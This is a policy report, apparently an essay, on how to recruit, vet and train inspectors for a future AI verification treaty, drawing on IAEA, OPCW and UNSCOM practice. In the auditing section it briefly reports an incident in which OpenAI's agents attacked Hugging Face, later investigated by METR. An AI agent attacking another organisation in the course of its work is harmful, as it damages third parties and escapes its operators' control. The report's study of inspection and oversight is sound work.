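### The American programme and its missing jobs

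The United States tried something more ambitious in the late 2000s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, set up the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative (NGSI), partly to replace its aging safeguards experts. *2013 Snapshot of NGSI Human Capital Development and Future Roadmap* (Scholz, Dewji et al., 2013) cites a staffing study which found that fewer than one in five specialists at the national laboratories was 44 or younger, and projected that more than 80% of the specialists would have left by 2024.

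NGSI began in 2008 with two pilots for 44 students. Both combined a course with work at a laboratory. *FY 2008 Next Generation Safeguards Initiative International Safeguards Education and Training Pilot* (Dreicer, Anzelon and colleagues, 2008) describes them in unusual detail.

The technical pilot took 28 students from 12 universities, mostly in nuclear engineering, physics and chemistry. For about three months, each worked with a mentor on a safeguards project at Los Alamos or Livermore, two of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. On Tuesday and Thursday afternoons in June, laboratory staff and Texas A&M faculty gave lectures, with a video link between the two sites. In July the students spent a week at Los Alamos practising with nuclear material. The whole course came to 56 hours, so they must have learned mostly on the job.

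The policy pilot took 16 students, nearly all from the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, home of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They had two weeks of lectures and exercises on safeguards law, its history and how analysts evaluate a whole country. Four then spent two months at Livermore writing research papers.

The students' complaints are useful to anyone planning a similar course. The technical group had such different levels of knowledge that many asked for separate beginners' and advanced classes. They also wanted smaller groups so everyone could use the equipment. The policy group valued the lectures but asked for more hands-on exercises and attention to current issues. For 2009 the organisers wrote an online introduction to be taken beforehand, put policy and technical students in the same classroom and had them prepare a mock evaluation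 of a state. Fifty people applied, and the organisers accepted 30.

*International Safeguards Technology and Policy Education and Training Pilot Programs* (Dreicer, Anzelon and colleagues, 2009) also reports what became of the four policy interns. A year later, three were still working on safeguards, two on fellowships at NNSA headquarters and one as an intern at Idaho National Laboratory. The fourth had moved to a programme that helps other countries secure or destroy weapons. The paper gives no such count for the technical group, which was seven times larger.

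Three out of four is a good result, but it is hard to credit the course with it. All three were in one-year placements, so they hadn't yet found permanent jobs. Most of the students had also already chosen the field. At least five of the 16 on the policy course had worked or interned at the IAEA before it began. One of the 16, David Peranteau, was a team leader in the IAEA's safeguards department by 2023, when he lectured on the VCDNP course in Vienna. He was already a graduate assistant at the James Martin Center in 2008 and might well have reached the IAEA without the course.

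The organisers could have learned more from the 2009 course. They turned down 20 of the 50 applicants, who were presumably about as interested in the subject as those they accepted. If they had asked all 50 five years later what they were doing, they would have had a rough comparison between the people who took the course and those who were turned down. Any AI programme with more applicants than places could do this by emailing its applicants.

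NGSI had 50 interns in 2008 and 110 in 2009, then between 50 and 100 a year until budget cuts brought the number below 40 in 2013. About a third of the interns came from nuclear engineering, and the rest included computer scientists and social scientists. More than 80% also took one of NGSI's short courses, and a third came back for another internship. The initiative also paid for one to four years of graduate study for selected students and supported courses at more than a dozen universities. It placed recent graduates at the laboratories and ran a two-week course at Idaho for people who might become inspectors.

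Scholz and colleagues call the number of alumni who stayed in the field high and encouraging but don't give it. The surveys they describe asked participants whether they were likely to pursue a career in safeguards, and most said they were. People tend to say yes to that question at the end of a course they enjoyed. In 2013, NGSI was building a database of past participants to get a better measure of how many stayed.

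By then the difficulty had moved from finding young people to employing them. *Beyond Human Capital Development*, an analysis from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes integrating entry-level staff into safeguards projects as one of NGSI's more serious challenges, because budgets were limited.

The best evidence on this is *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization* (Gallucci and Poe, 2015), a survey of Americans who had returned from jobs at the IAEA. Of the 35 people contacted, 20 replied. Eighteen of the 20 thought they had come home with valuable expertise, but more than half spent less than one day a week on safeguards, and five spent no time on it at all. Most wanted to do more but couldn't, usually for lack of money, since the laboratories that had hired them for their safeguards experience had no safeguards projects to put them on. One former inspector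 had an administrative job at a company that made verification equipment.

Gallucci and Poe concluded that the field might be oversaturated and advised the NNSA to help returning staff find work elsewhere in government. Twenty replies are too few to prove that, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But the survey is consistent with the Pacific Northwest analysis. NGSI had planned for a wave of retirements without securing the budget to employ the replacements. The NNSA has still kept investing in young people. In 2020 it launched a Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which, according to Berkeley Lab, includes a fellowship for future leaders in the field.

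No inspectorate is hiring for AI yet, so a school that trained a hundred AI inspectors in 2027 would probably lose nearly all of them to better-paid work before anyone needed them. Until there is a treaty, a feeder programme should teach skills that are also useful in other jobs and keep track of who has them.

### A first feeder for AI verification

Parts of a route into AI inspection already exist. Computer engineering departments teach hardware security, though for other purposes. Fellowships such as MATS and those of the Centre for the Governance of AI pair early-career researchers with mentors for about three months to work on AI safety or policy. The Alva Myrdal Centre's research sprint in April 2026 had participants study the record of past treaties. The fellowships and the sprint produce papers and researchers, which the field needs, but an inspectorate would also need people who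 have opened a server and can tell whether someone has tampered with it.

The 2008 technical pilot is a good model for the missing part. Students would spend a summer working on a verification project wherever the equipment is, with two afternoons of lectures a week and a practical week at the end. Possible hosts include Lucid Computing's test site, Amodo's trial rack, university computing centres and Britain's AI Security Institute. Computer science and policy students should do at least one exercise together, and a short online module beforehand would cover basics such as what an accelerator is. Hosts that sell verification products would have an interest in teaching their own method, so students should ideally see more than one method.

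Graduates of such a course also need posts to move into. NGSI's year-long fellowships at headquarters kept two of its first four policy interns in the field. An AI equivalent could place graduates with government AI institutes, export control offices or cybersecurity agencies, all of which could use their skills even without a treaty.

An AI inspectorate could not copy the IAEA's entry rule word for word. Nobody in 2026 has five years' experience with the H100, because Nvidia started selling it in 2022. Five years of work on servers, chips, security or audits would be a more sensible requirement, and the inspectorate could then teach what is specific to AI.

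### Experienced people who could start sooner

The first inspectors may have to come from other professions, so the table shows what likely recruits from each would bring to the inspection tasks identified earlier. It is a judgement about typical careers, and individuals will differ.

| Background | Tasks they could learn fastest | What they would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre engineer | Counting accelerators, watching repairs, confirming that machines are off | Treaty rights, sampling, writing findings that a hostile lawyer will read |
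| Chip security researcher | Checking for tampering, examining taps and sensors | Experience of working data centres, speed |
| Machine learning engineer | Recomputation, reading code and training logs | Hardware, the discipline to ignore what the treaty excludes |
| Auditor | Comparing records with declarations, interviewing | Knowledge of servers and model training |
| Nuclear or chemical inspector | Conduct on site, interviewing, dealing with an uncooperative host | Almost everything about AI |

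Data-centre engineers are probably the best people to recruit first. Counting and identifying hardware would be among the first jobs under any treaty, and these engineers already handle hardware daily. They should also be easier to afford than frontier AI engineers, whose pay is far above an inspector's. Chip security researchers would be harder to find, but an inspectorate needs fewer of them, and some could work part time from a university laboratory.

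All of them except the former inspectors would need to learn distrust. The training officer who spoke to the IAEA Bulletin in 2006 said this could be difficult for scientists, whose profession depends on trust. Nangonya said you have to think like a cop. An engineer who has spent ten years helping colleagues repair racks may find it just as hard to treat a helpful technician as a possible cheat. Even recruits with long experience need training. One recruit the IAEA interviewed had been a safety engineer at Indonesia's atomic energy agency for 20 years, and he said the course had taught him new things about safeguards.

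Experienced people will also consider their job prospects after inspection work. The IAEA's 2025 notice offers a three-year contract. Some of the returned staff in Gallucci and Poe's survey found that employers outside the field saw their time at the agency as a curiosity. AI engineers would find it easier to get another job, but three years away from such a fast-moving field could leave their skills badly out of date. Governments could offer shorter secondments with a right to return, and let inspectors spend part of each year on technical work.

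### Auditing as a training ground

Auditing is the one profession that may soon employ large numbers of people to check AI developers. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. California may go further. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the state's legislature has passed SB 813, which would require a state agency to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by 1 January 2028. In June 2026, the EU appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel for its AI Act.

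Certification could give people several years of relevant paid work before they apply to an AI inspectorate, as nuclear power plants did for the IAEA. It would also produce a list of who is qualified. A future inspectorate would benefit from asking California early what evidence of competence the state will require from a verifier's staff. If the certificate covers only the organisation, it will be weak evidence of any one employee's competence.

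An audit differs from an inspection in ways that could teach bad habits. The developer usually knows the auditor is coming and often provides the means to do the work. Stan describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, and ran the inquiry with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This may have been the only practical way to do the job, but a treaty inspector who relied so heavily on the inspected party's money and software would have trouble convincing anyone else of the result.

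Auditors would make good recruits for checking evaluation reports and interviewing staff, and they should get extra practice with hosts who are hiding something.

### Candidates from countries without frontier AI firms

The companies that train the most advanced models are concentrated in the United States and China. If an international inspectorate recruited only people who had worked at them, most of its staff would be citizens of the two countries they were inspecting, and other governments would have good reason to doubt the findings.

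The IAEA faced a milder form of this problem and made some progress. In 2001, 38% of the inspectors in its inspection divisions came from developing countries. Recruitment, traineeships and the growth of nuclear industry in those countries may all have contributed, but the figures don't show how much each did.

Many countries without a frontier AI company have commercial data centres, university clusters and people who maintain them, whereas a country without reactors can't easily give its engineers experience of one. A trainee could learn basic inspection tasks, such as identifying accelerators, checking seals and tracing power supplies, on one rack of ordinary servers, and could practise recomputation on a small model that takes an hour to train. Trainees would need a large site only for later exercises, such as finding a disguised training run among thousands of machines.

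An AI traineeship could do more of its teaching in the trainees' own countries. The IAEA already does something similar through COMPASS, which helps governments set up national systems for tracking nuclear material. In the year to June 2025, the agency and its partners delivered 20 activities in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, including two national courses and a mock inspection. An AI version could train officials to count and declare their country's accelerators. Some of those officials would later make credible inspectors because they would have seen firsthand how declarations are written and where errors occur.

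After that, promising candidates could spend several months at a verification laboratory or a large data centre abroad. The traineeship's terms are a reasonable starting point: nomination by a government, a technical degree, a living allowance and preference for countries with few staff. But the organisers should open some places to direct application, because a ministry may nominate the people it finds convenient, and should settle in advance what job each trainee will return to. Nangonya told the IAEA Bulletin that many inspectors from developing countries struggled to find work at home that matched their specialised expertise. A regulator, a national cybersecurity agency or the operator of a public computing centre could each use someone with these skills, and a few years there would give trainees experience they can't get from a first traineeship.

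## Vetting, secrecy rules and the training of foreign nationals

An inspectorate with staff from many countries has to decide what each trainee may see. People often use the word "clearance" for this, but it covers three different decisions. A government grants a national security clearance after a background check, which lets the person see that government's secrets. An international body vets its staff and makes them promise to keep what they learn confidential. Finally, a state due to receive inspectors accepts or refuses each of them by name, which is called designation.

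Passing one of these checks can make another harder to pass. Beijing may be especially reluctant to let an American engineer with a high clearance into a Chinese data centre, partly because of the clearance. If the first AI inspectors work for national governments, they will probably need clearances anyway, since their briefings would draw on intelligence. An international inspectorate couldn't require a clearance, because no government's clearance would satisfy all the others.

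### The rules at the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA's agreements with states include a duty of secrecy. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the agency's model text, requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may give specific information only to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards work. If a state considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to read the documents on its own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. Rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already barred staff from telling industrial secrets to anyone but the Director General and colleagues he had authorised.

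The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, goes into more detail about individual employees. Each post has a written description that specifies how much confidential information its holder may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. Inspectors may request only the information their task requires and must not record irrelevant information they come across. Their performance reviews cover how well they protect secrets. The Director-General can discipline people who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity.

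Some of these rules are easy to break by accident. According to the OPCW (2008), staff may pass confidential material only to a state's official representatives, so an inspector can't simply hand a report to a friendly diplomat from home. Trainees should practise handling that situation during the course.

AI companies would probably find two parts of the system weak. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secret leaked could not claim compensation from it. Five years of secrecy is probably long enough to protect a training method, but it may be too short for a flaw in a chip that data centres still use.

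To designate an inspector, the IAEA sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. It can also object at any later time, and the agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives states less room to obstruct. An inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within 30 days, so a government can't block someone by failing to reply. A later objection takes effect after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that team. An AI treaty should copy all these provisions.

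The convention also bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from challenge inspection teams, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. If an AI treaty had the same rule and the United States challenged China over a suspected data centre, neither American nor Chinese inspectors could take part, which would exclude much of the world's expertise in frontier AI. The school would therefore have to train inspectors from other countries to the highest standard, since they would do the hardest inspections.

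### When a state refuses inspectors

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. These inspectors specialized in enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or bombs. Grossi condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it.

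Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion of inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Dawn (2023) reported that, according to a diplomat in Vienna, Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and the team already had no Americans or Britons. One unnamed diplomat is weak evidence, but the account fits the reason Iran gave.

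A right of refusal lets a state keep out someone it believes to be a spy, and few governments would sign a treaty without one. It also lets a state exclude the inspectors most likely to catch it breaking the treaty. Suppose an AI inspectorate has nine specialists in tampered chips, six of them from NATO countries. If a host state fell out with NATO, the inspectorate could be left with three specialists to send there. It should spread each specialist skill across countries that are unlikely to fall out with the same host, even if that means training a few more people than the workload requires. It could also ask the main host states for provisional acceptance before a trainee starts specialist training. The state could still change its mind, but waiting 30 days is better than spending months training someone who can't be sent.

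None of this helps if a state refuses to admit any inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of paving the way for the attack with a critical report. Grossi stood by the report and denied that it had given the attack diplomatic cover, according to Ynetnews' *Iran cuts off IAEA access as tensions over bombed nuclear sites deepen*. As of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

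### Did the UN inspectors in Iraq serve American intelligence?

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent most of the 1990s searching for Iraq's banned weapons, and many of its experts were on loan from governments. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the accusation was at least partly true.

The best evidence concerns radio interception. A *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*, reported that the United States had monitored coded communications around Saddam Hussein on and off for nearly three years. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says the Clinton administration confirmed installing equipment in Iraq to do this. The Arms Control Association also reported that the administration gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard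 Butler, and his American deputy the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same organisations guarded both the illicit weapons and the regime.

That defence has some merit. UNSCOM needed to know how Iraq was hiding weapons, and it intercepted some Iraqi communications itself. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply radio scanners, and inspectors at first carried them around Iraq in backpacks, officials told Time. But the Iraqis could not tell whether an intercepted message would help someone find a missile or choose a target for an air strike.

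The other allegations are less certain. In March 1999 the *Post* reported that American agents had also rigged UNSCOM's equipment and offices, without permission, to listen to Iraqi military commanders. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing about such an operation. They may well have been telling the truth, since the *Post* had reported that UNSCOM didn't know about it. Ritter alleged that CIA officers had served on inspection teams, including nine who were in Iraq during a coup attempt in 1996. CBS News, citing *The New York Times*, noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims.

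According to Global Policy Forum, Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anyone, and Annan's spokesman said there was no evidence that it had assisted American intelligence. Butler may have been right about what UNSCOM did, but the United States had still used its access to spy.

The inspections had already stopped before the reports appeared, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, Scoblic (1999) linked the commission's apparent demise to Iraq's refusal to disarm and the split in the Security Council. But the reports gave the commission's critics a good argument against bringing it back. RFE/RL reported that Russia's UN envoy said Butler could not be trusted, and that France wanted a system that did not rely on officials loaned by governments. The UN's next inspection body for Iraq, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly.

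AI inspectors would face the same suspicion whenever they arrived with a network tap. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host examine inspectors' equipment on arrival, with members of the inspection team present. Trainee inspectors should practise going through that check and refusing requests for information from their own governments.

An inspectorate can still accept intelligence from states. In Gevorgyan (2026), *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that the supplying state often insists on anonymity and that the agency can't independently verify what it receives. He thinks such material can justify asking questions, but that the agency needs further evidence before it does more. Headquarters analysts should learn to treat intelligence the same way.

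### Foreign trainees at Los Alamos

The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos teaches foreign nationals to measure plutonium, and all new IAEA inspectors take a two-week course there. Summerscales (2026), in *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*, describes a dedicated training laboratory stocked with plutonium and many forms of uranium, some of it highly enriched. According to the programme's director, Marc Ruch, a class can start at 8:30 and finish at 5:00 without "hours of security every day".

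Foreign nationals go through the same streamlined security process as other trainees. The basic course is open to almost anyone who can pay the fee and usually sells out within a day. Los Alamos created a special course for Japan's nuclear authorities in 2011 and another for China's in 2023, so political rivalry does not always rule out such training.

Summerscales does not list the checks that foreigners undergo before they arrive, so another school could copy the arrangement of the building from this account but not the vetting procedure. Although losing plutonium would be dangerous, trainees don't learn secrets by measuring it. The laboratory publishes the methods in an open-access textbook of more than 700 pages. Security staff don't have to escort each class past weapons work, and they can presumably concentrate on the material.

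An AI school could have a building with real accelerators, servers and network switches, but no valuable models or outside customers, and keep these machines off any company's network. Trainees could then open any server and read any file, though the school would still have to prevent theft and tampering.

### What an AI trainee might learn

A working data centre is much harder to open to trainees. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists model theft, stolen data and poisoned training data among the main threats. Customers often share hardware, so someone who breaks out of one customer's software may reach another's. Operators also log users' requests and the model's answers, so an inspector who reads those logs could see a great deal of private information. The draft leaves buildings and personnel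 to a separate project, so it has no rule for admitting foreign trainees.

The table lists what a trainee might learn that someone would want to protect, and how a school could avoid exposing it.

| Information | Why it needs protection | What a school could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it | A small model trained for the course, or openly published weights |
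| Training methods | They could save a rival months of experiments | Published code with planted violations |
| Chip designs | They could help someone copy a chip or defeat its security | Older boards and published designs |
| Customer data | Requests may contain medical, personal or business secrets | Invented records |
| Security weaknesses | Attackers can use them until the operator fixes them | Flaws that the operator has already fixed, or planted ones |
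| Limits of detection methods | They tell a cheat how much to hide and where | Open teaching of the method, with measured failure rates kept back |

Information about the limits of detection methods needs particular care. In the earlier example, a site declared 1,024 accelerators and inspectors checked 66 of them. If ten entries were false and inspectors recognised nine in ten of the false entries they checked, they would miss the cheating about 55% of the time. If they recognised only half, they would miss it about 72% of the time. A host would learn the sample size on the first visit, but would not learn how often inspectors fail to recognise a false entry unless someone told it.

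Exam results are sensitive for the same reason. A state that knew each inspector's marks could accept weak inspectors and refuse strong ones. A designation notice should therefore include the inspector's qualification but not the score.

### Open, restricted and host-controlled training

Most of the teaching can be open to anyone, including students from countries outside the treaty, because very little in it would help anyone cheat. This open tier would cover how data centres work, treaty law, sampling, interviewing, seals and the identification of common accelerators. Trainees could also practise recomputation on a small model built for the course. Officials and company staff who will host inspections should attend too, because hosts who understand what inspectors want are easier to work with.

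Restricted training would cover the measured failure rates of verification methods, the ways red teams have beaten them, and weaknesses in the inspectors' own equipment. It should be open only to people whom an inspectorate has hired or provisionally selected, once they have been vetted and have signed a secrecy agreement. Each person should attend only the classes their job requires, as under the OPCW's position descriptions. An interviewer, for example, doesn't need to know which kinds of tampering a scanner misses. A government running a national programme could limit these classes to its own cleared citizens and perhaps those of close allies.

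An international school would have to admit citizens of the countries it inspects, and a secrecy agreement may not stop a determined government from questioning its own citizens. The inspectorate should assume that the major powers will eventually learn whatever it teaches to a large class. It should prefer methods that still work when the inspected country understands them, such as choosing samples at random on the day of the inspection. Only a few specialists should know about the weaknesses it can't remove.

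Some training has to take place at a real data centre, chip factory or AI company. The host would decide what trainees may see and admit only named people it had accepted, normally those close to their first inspection. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes precautions such a host could take. British companies may cover unrelated equipment, log off computers and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. Officials escort the team throughout and check that its hard drives are blank before it leaves. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee also accompanies IAEA inspectors, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*.

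The British guide warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because inspectors may suspect a company that covers everything. Training produces no findings, so a host can cover far more. But trainees who see only covered racks will learn little, so the school should agree with the host beforehand on what they need to see. It could ask to read sensitive designs on the host's premises, as IAEA inspectors do.

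### Can teaching count as an export?

A school can break US export law without sending anything abroad. The Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation can count as a release, as can letting someone look at equipment if that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents. The regulations also exclude published information and what universities teach in their regular catalogue courses.

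The rules can cover a lesson on AI hardware only if it reveals technology, which here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, including to install or repair it. A trainee learns no such information by comparing serial numbers or photographing a seal. Lessons on servicing a server may include some, although manufacturers publish much of what a technician needs. The rules are much more likely to cover unpublished chip designs and the source code of a chip's built-in software.

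The new licence requirement in Washington's 2022 and 2023 controls on advanced AI chips did not cover deemed exports. That exemption would be a risky basis for a course, because the Commerce Department asked for comments on it in 2023 and has changed the chip rules several times since, and other controls may cover the same technology. A 2021 rule on "intrusion software" could also affect a class on breaking into servers, though the rule exempts the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

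The open tier should therefore need few licences or none. Before foreign trainees attend a class on unpublished designs or attack tools, the school should ask the Commerce Department for a written opinion based on the current rules, and leave time to apply for a licence in case one is required. Shipping accelerators to a school abroad is an ordinary export, and the United States requires a licence for China and some other destinations.

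Negotiators could remove much of this difficulty. The same regulations already contain a licence exception for IAEA safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States could add an AI inspectorate to that exception, with wording that covers training as well as inspections.

### Staff who come from AI companies, or hope to join one

Inspectorates will want people from AI companies because few others can read the code for a large training run. Many of these recruits will later want to go back. An inspector who hopes to return to a company may be too lenient with it, while one who left on bad terms may be too harsh. Owning shares in an inspected company is a more direct problem, since an adverse finding could reduce their value.

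The rules for chemical inspectors deal with only part of this problem. Members of an inspection team may not do business for personal profit in the country they are inspecting, and former staff must keep the secrets they learned. Neither rule stops an inspector from taking a job with a competitor of a company they have inspected. British officials can make sure that a hard drive is blank, but nobody can erase a training method from an engineer's memory, and the engineer may use it in a new job without meaning to.

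An AI inspectorate should require staff to declare their shares in AI and chip companies and sell them before they start. It should also keep them off work involving a former employer for perhaps two years. A waiting period before they can join a competitor is harder to justify because of the pay gap. On the earlier salary estimates, a year's wait on full inspector's pay would cost the inspectorate at most about $130,000 per person, but would cost a senior frontier engineer at least $370,000 in lost earnings. That is a good reason to limit the waiting period to people who read companies' code or unpublished methods, not those who only count accelerators, and to tell them about it before they apply.

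Secondments, in which a company lends an employee and promises to take them back, make recruitment easier but worsen the conflict of interest. A secondee from one of the six companies in the White House accord could not credibly inspect that company, and its rivals would object to a visit from a competitor's employee. China would also have an obvious reason to refuse secondees. They would be more useful as instructors in the open tier, where they could teach how training runs work and build realistic practice records. The school should keep them out of the restricted classes so that no company learns from its own employee what inspectors tend to miss.

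## The first course for new inspectors

Because new inspectors come from such different professions, the IAEA and the OPCW put them through a first course before sending them into the field.

### What the IAEA teaches first

In 2001 the IAEA's Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards lasted ten weeks. According to the IAEA Bulletin, it gave recruits a common grounding in the nuclear fuel cycle and the agency's responsibilities. It then taught them to check a facility's accounts of its nuclear material, use seals and cameras, and measure material without damaging it.

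*The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011) presents slides from one module of the course. The slides cover the agency's legal authority and then explain what inspectors are trying to detect. For plutonium, the agency looks for losses of 8 kilograms or more, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It aims to detect a loss within one month if the plutonium is ready to use and within three months if it is still inside spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing, it allows a year. These deadlines determine how often inspectors visit.

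To check for such losses, inspectors examine the records, count and identify the items, and measure some of the material themselves. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has disturbed it since the last visit. Zahradnik describes safeguards as an audit system, and the IAEA's photo essay *Training the Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006) compares inspectors to external auditors. Auditing, counting and sealing work on servers much as they do on fuel, so an AI course needs entirely new science only for measurement.

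The slides also include a clear example of failure. One map shows the facilities Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear site before 1991, including two reactors and a fuel laboratory. A second map shows the other buildings on the site that housed the secret weapons programme, where Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment and working on weapon design. Zahradnik explains that the older agreements were based on the assumption that a state had declared everything. New inspectors should learn this early, because after weeks of training to check declarations, they may start to assume the declarations are complete.

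Recruits then have to pass tests. The IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) describes 13 of them waiting for their results after a three-month course with written and oral tests. In one question, they had to identify the correct statements about the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Such a question can test whether recruits know their rights of access, but not whether they would insist on them when a plant manager is impatient.

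### The reactor exercise and the first year

The IAEA tests that in the Comprehensive Inspection Exercise, which takes place at a nuclear power plant. In the version the IAEA Bulletin described in 2001, recruits learned how the plant and its accounting system worked, audited the records, verified fresh and spent fuel, and practised with seals and cameras. They documented everything as they would in a normal inspection. More recently, the Czech Republic has provided its Dukovany plant for the exercise. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which lists work for which the agency wants outside support, shows recruits there checking fresh fuel and discussing next steps with the Czech authorities.

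At a working plant, recruits also learn how much of an inspection is taken up by preliminaries. In Henriques's timeline of a routine visit, the opening meeting, a first look at the accounts, a radiation scan and putting on protective clothing take about two hours before the inspector enters the reactor hall. An inspector who plans six hours of checks for a seven-hour visit will have to leave some out, and it is better to make that mistake during training.

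The exercise can run only if someone lends the agency a plant. More than 25 of the agency's courses need access to a facility, which member states provide. After Covid restricted visits, the IAEA wanted guaranteed access for ten high-priority courses a year over five years. An AI school would also depend on access, in its case from data-centre owners, and a company with paying customers may be less willing to help than a government that supports the treaty. The treaty could require each party to provide a site for an agreed number of training days a year.

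After the exercise, new inspectors go into the field. Henriques reports that a more experienced inspector typically supervises their first assignments and that each has a mentor for the first year. Within a year or two they take further courses on instruments and more complicated facilities. The IAEA says in a vacancy notice for its 2025 intake that inspectors take responsibility for a particular facility, site or country only after training and mentoring. This lets newcomers make mistakes in a single measurement before they are responsible for the agency's conclusions about a whole country.

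### How the OPCW's course compares

The OPCW hires its inspectors as specialists, and its notice *Inspector (P-3)*, for posts starting in August 2026, covers four kinds. Analytical chemists plan the sampling and review the results. Production technologists calculate whether the chemicals entering a plant match those leaving it. Munitions specialists identify weapons, and health and safety specialists, who must be registered paramedics, look after the team. The jobs overlap, since even the paramedics help to evaluate declared weapons and watch their destruction. Recruits therefore need a common course as well as their own specialism.

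| Course | Length | New inspectors | What the length covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2001 | 10 weeks | Not stated | The introductory course, without the reactor exercise |
| IAEA, 2010 | 3 months | 13 | The course and its closing exercise |
| IAEA, 2016 | 5 to 6 months | 15 to 25 a year | All training and tests before field work |
| OPCW, 2017 | 10 weeks | 7 | Initial training for chemists and production technologists |
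| OPCW, 2020 | 14 weeks | 7 | Initial training |
| OPCW, 2023 | 12 weeks | 7 | Initial training |
| OPCW, 2024 | 12 weeks | 11 | Initial training |

The IAEA's training seems to have more than doubled in length between 2001 and 2016, but the figures cover different things, so the real increase was probably smaller. The notice for the 2025 intake gives a start date of February or March but no duration, so five to six months is still the best figure for the IAEA's total preparation.

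The OPCW's courses have varied less. OPCW (2017) describes the shortest, which combined theory with practical exercises and mock inspections. It may have been short because it included only two of the four specialisms. OPCW (2020) reports that six governments supported the 14-week course. The organisation's annual reports, OPCW (2024) and OPCW (2025), mention the 12-week courses. Britain supported a mock inspection for the most recent group.

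The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) also lists separate certificates for particular skills. Inspectors must take a course in handling real chemical warfare agents, and a certificate in the chemistry of the most tightly controlled chemicals is mandatory. Analytical chemists must renew their own certificate to keep their operational status. An AI inspectorate should copy this system. A team leader could not tell from a single diploma whether someone is qualified to examine a tampered circuit board, and a certificate in identifying accelerators will go out of date much sooner than one in interviewing.

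It is hard to judge how demanding either organisation's tests are. All 11 recruits who joined the OPCW in September 2024 completed their training. Either the organisation had chosen them well or the tests were easy to pass, and only comparing test results with later fieldwork would show which. The IAEA might struggle to make that comparison, since its 2022–2023 programme warns of "possible gaps in training records". An AI school should record every test result from its first class onwards.

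The OPCW requires recruits to pass a fitness test that includes heat tolerance, because they may have to work in a fully sealed protective suit. The course for AI inspectors can leave out this requirement, since they won't need such a suit and the host's technicians can lift any heavy equipment. Inspectors will still need some instruction in electrical safety and in protecting their hearing, since data halls are loud.

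### A twelve-week course for AI inspectors

The table outlines a proposed course that no inspectorate has taught. The last column shows which parts come from existing practice and which are new.

| Week | Subject | Main exercise | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treaty law, inspectors' powers and secrecy | Deal with a host who refuses a lawful request, then with a colleague who makes an unlawful one | IAEA subject, new exercise |
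| 2 | How an AI data centre is built | Follow a declared cluster from its power supply to its network | New, replaces the nuclear fuel cycle |
| 3 | Identifying servers and accelerators | Match hardware to a list with planted errors | IAEA item counting, new content |
| 4 | Declarations and sampling | Draw samples from a fictional site with 5,000 servers | IAEA accountancy, new example |
| 5 | Training and inference | Run both on a small cluster and compare the traces they leave | New |
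| 6–7 | Records audit | Find contradictions in a month of job logs, repair records and electricity bills | IAEA method, new records |
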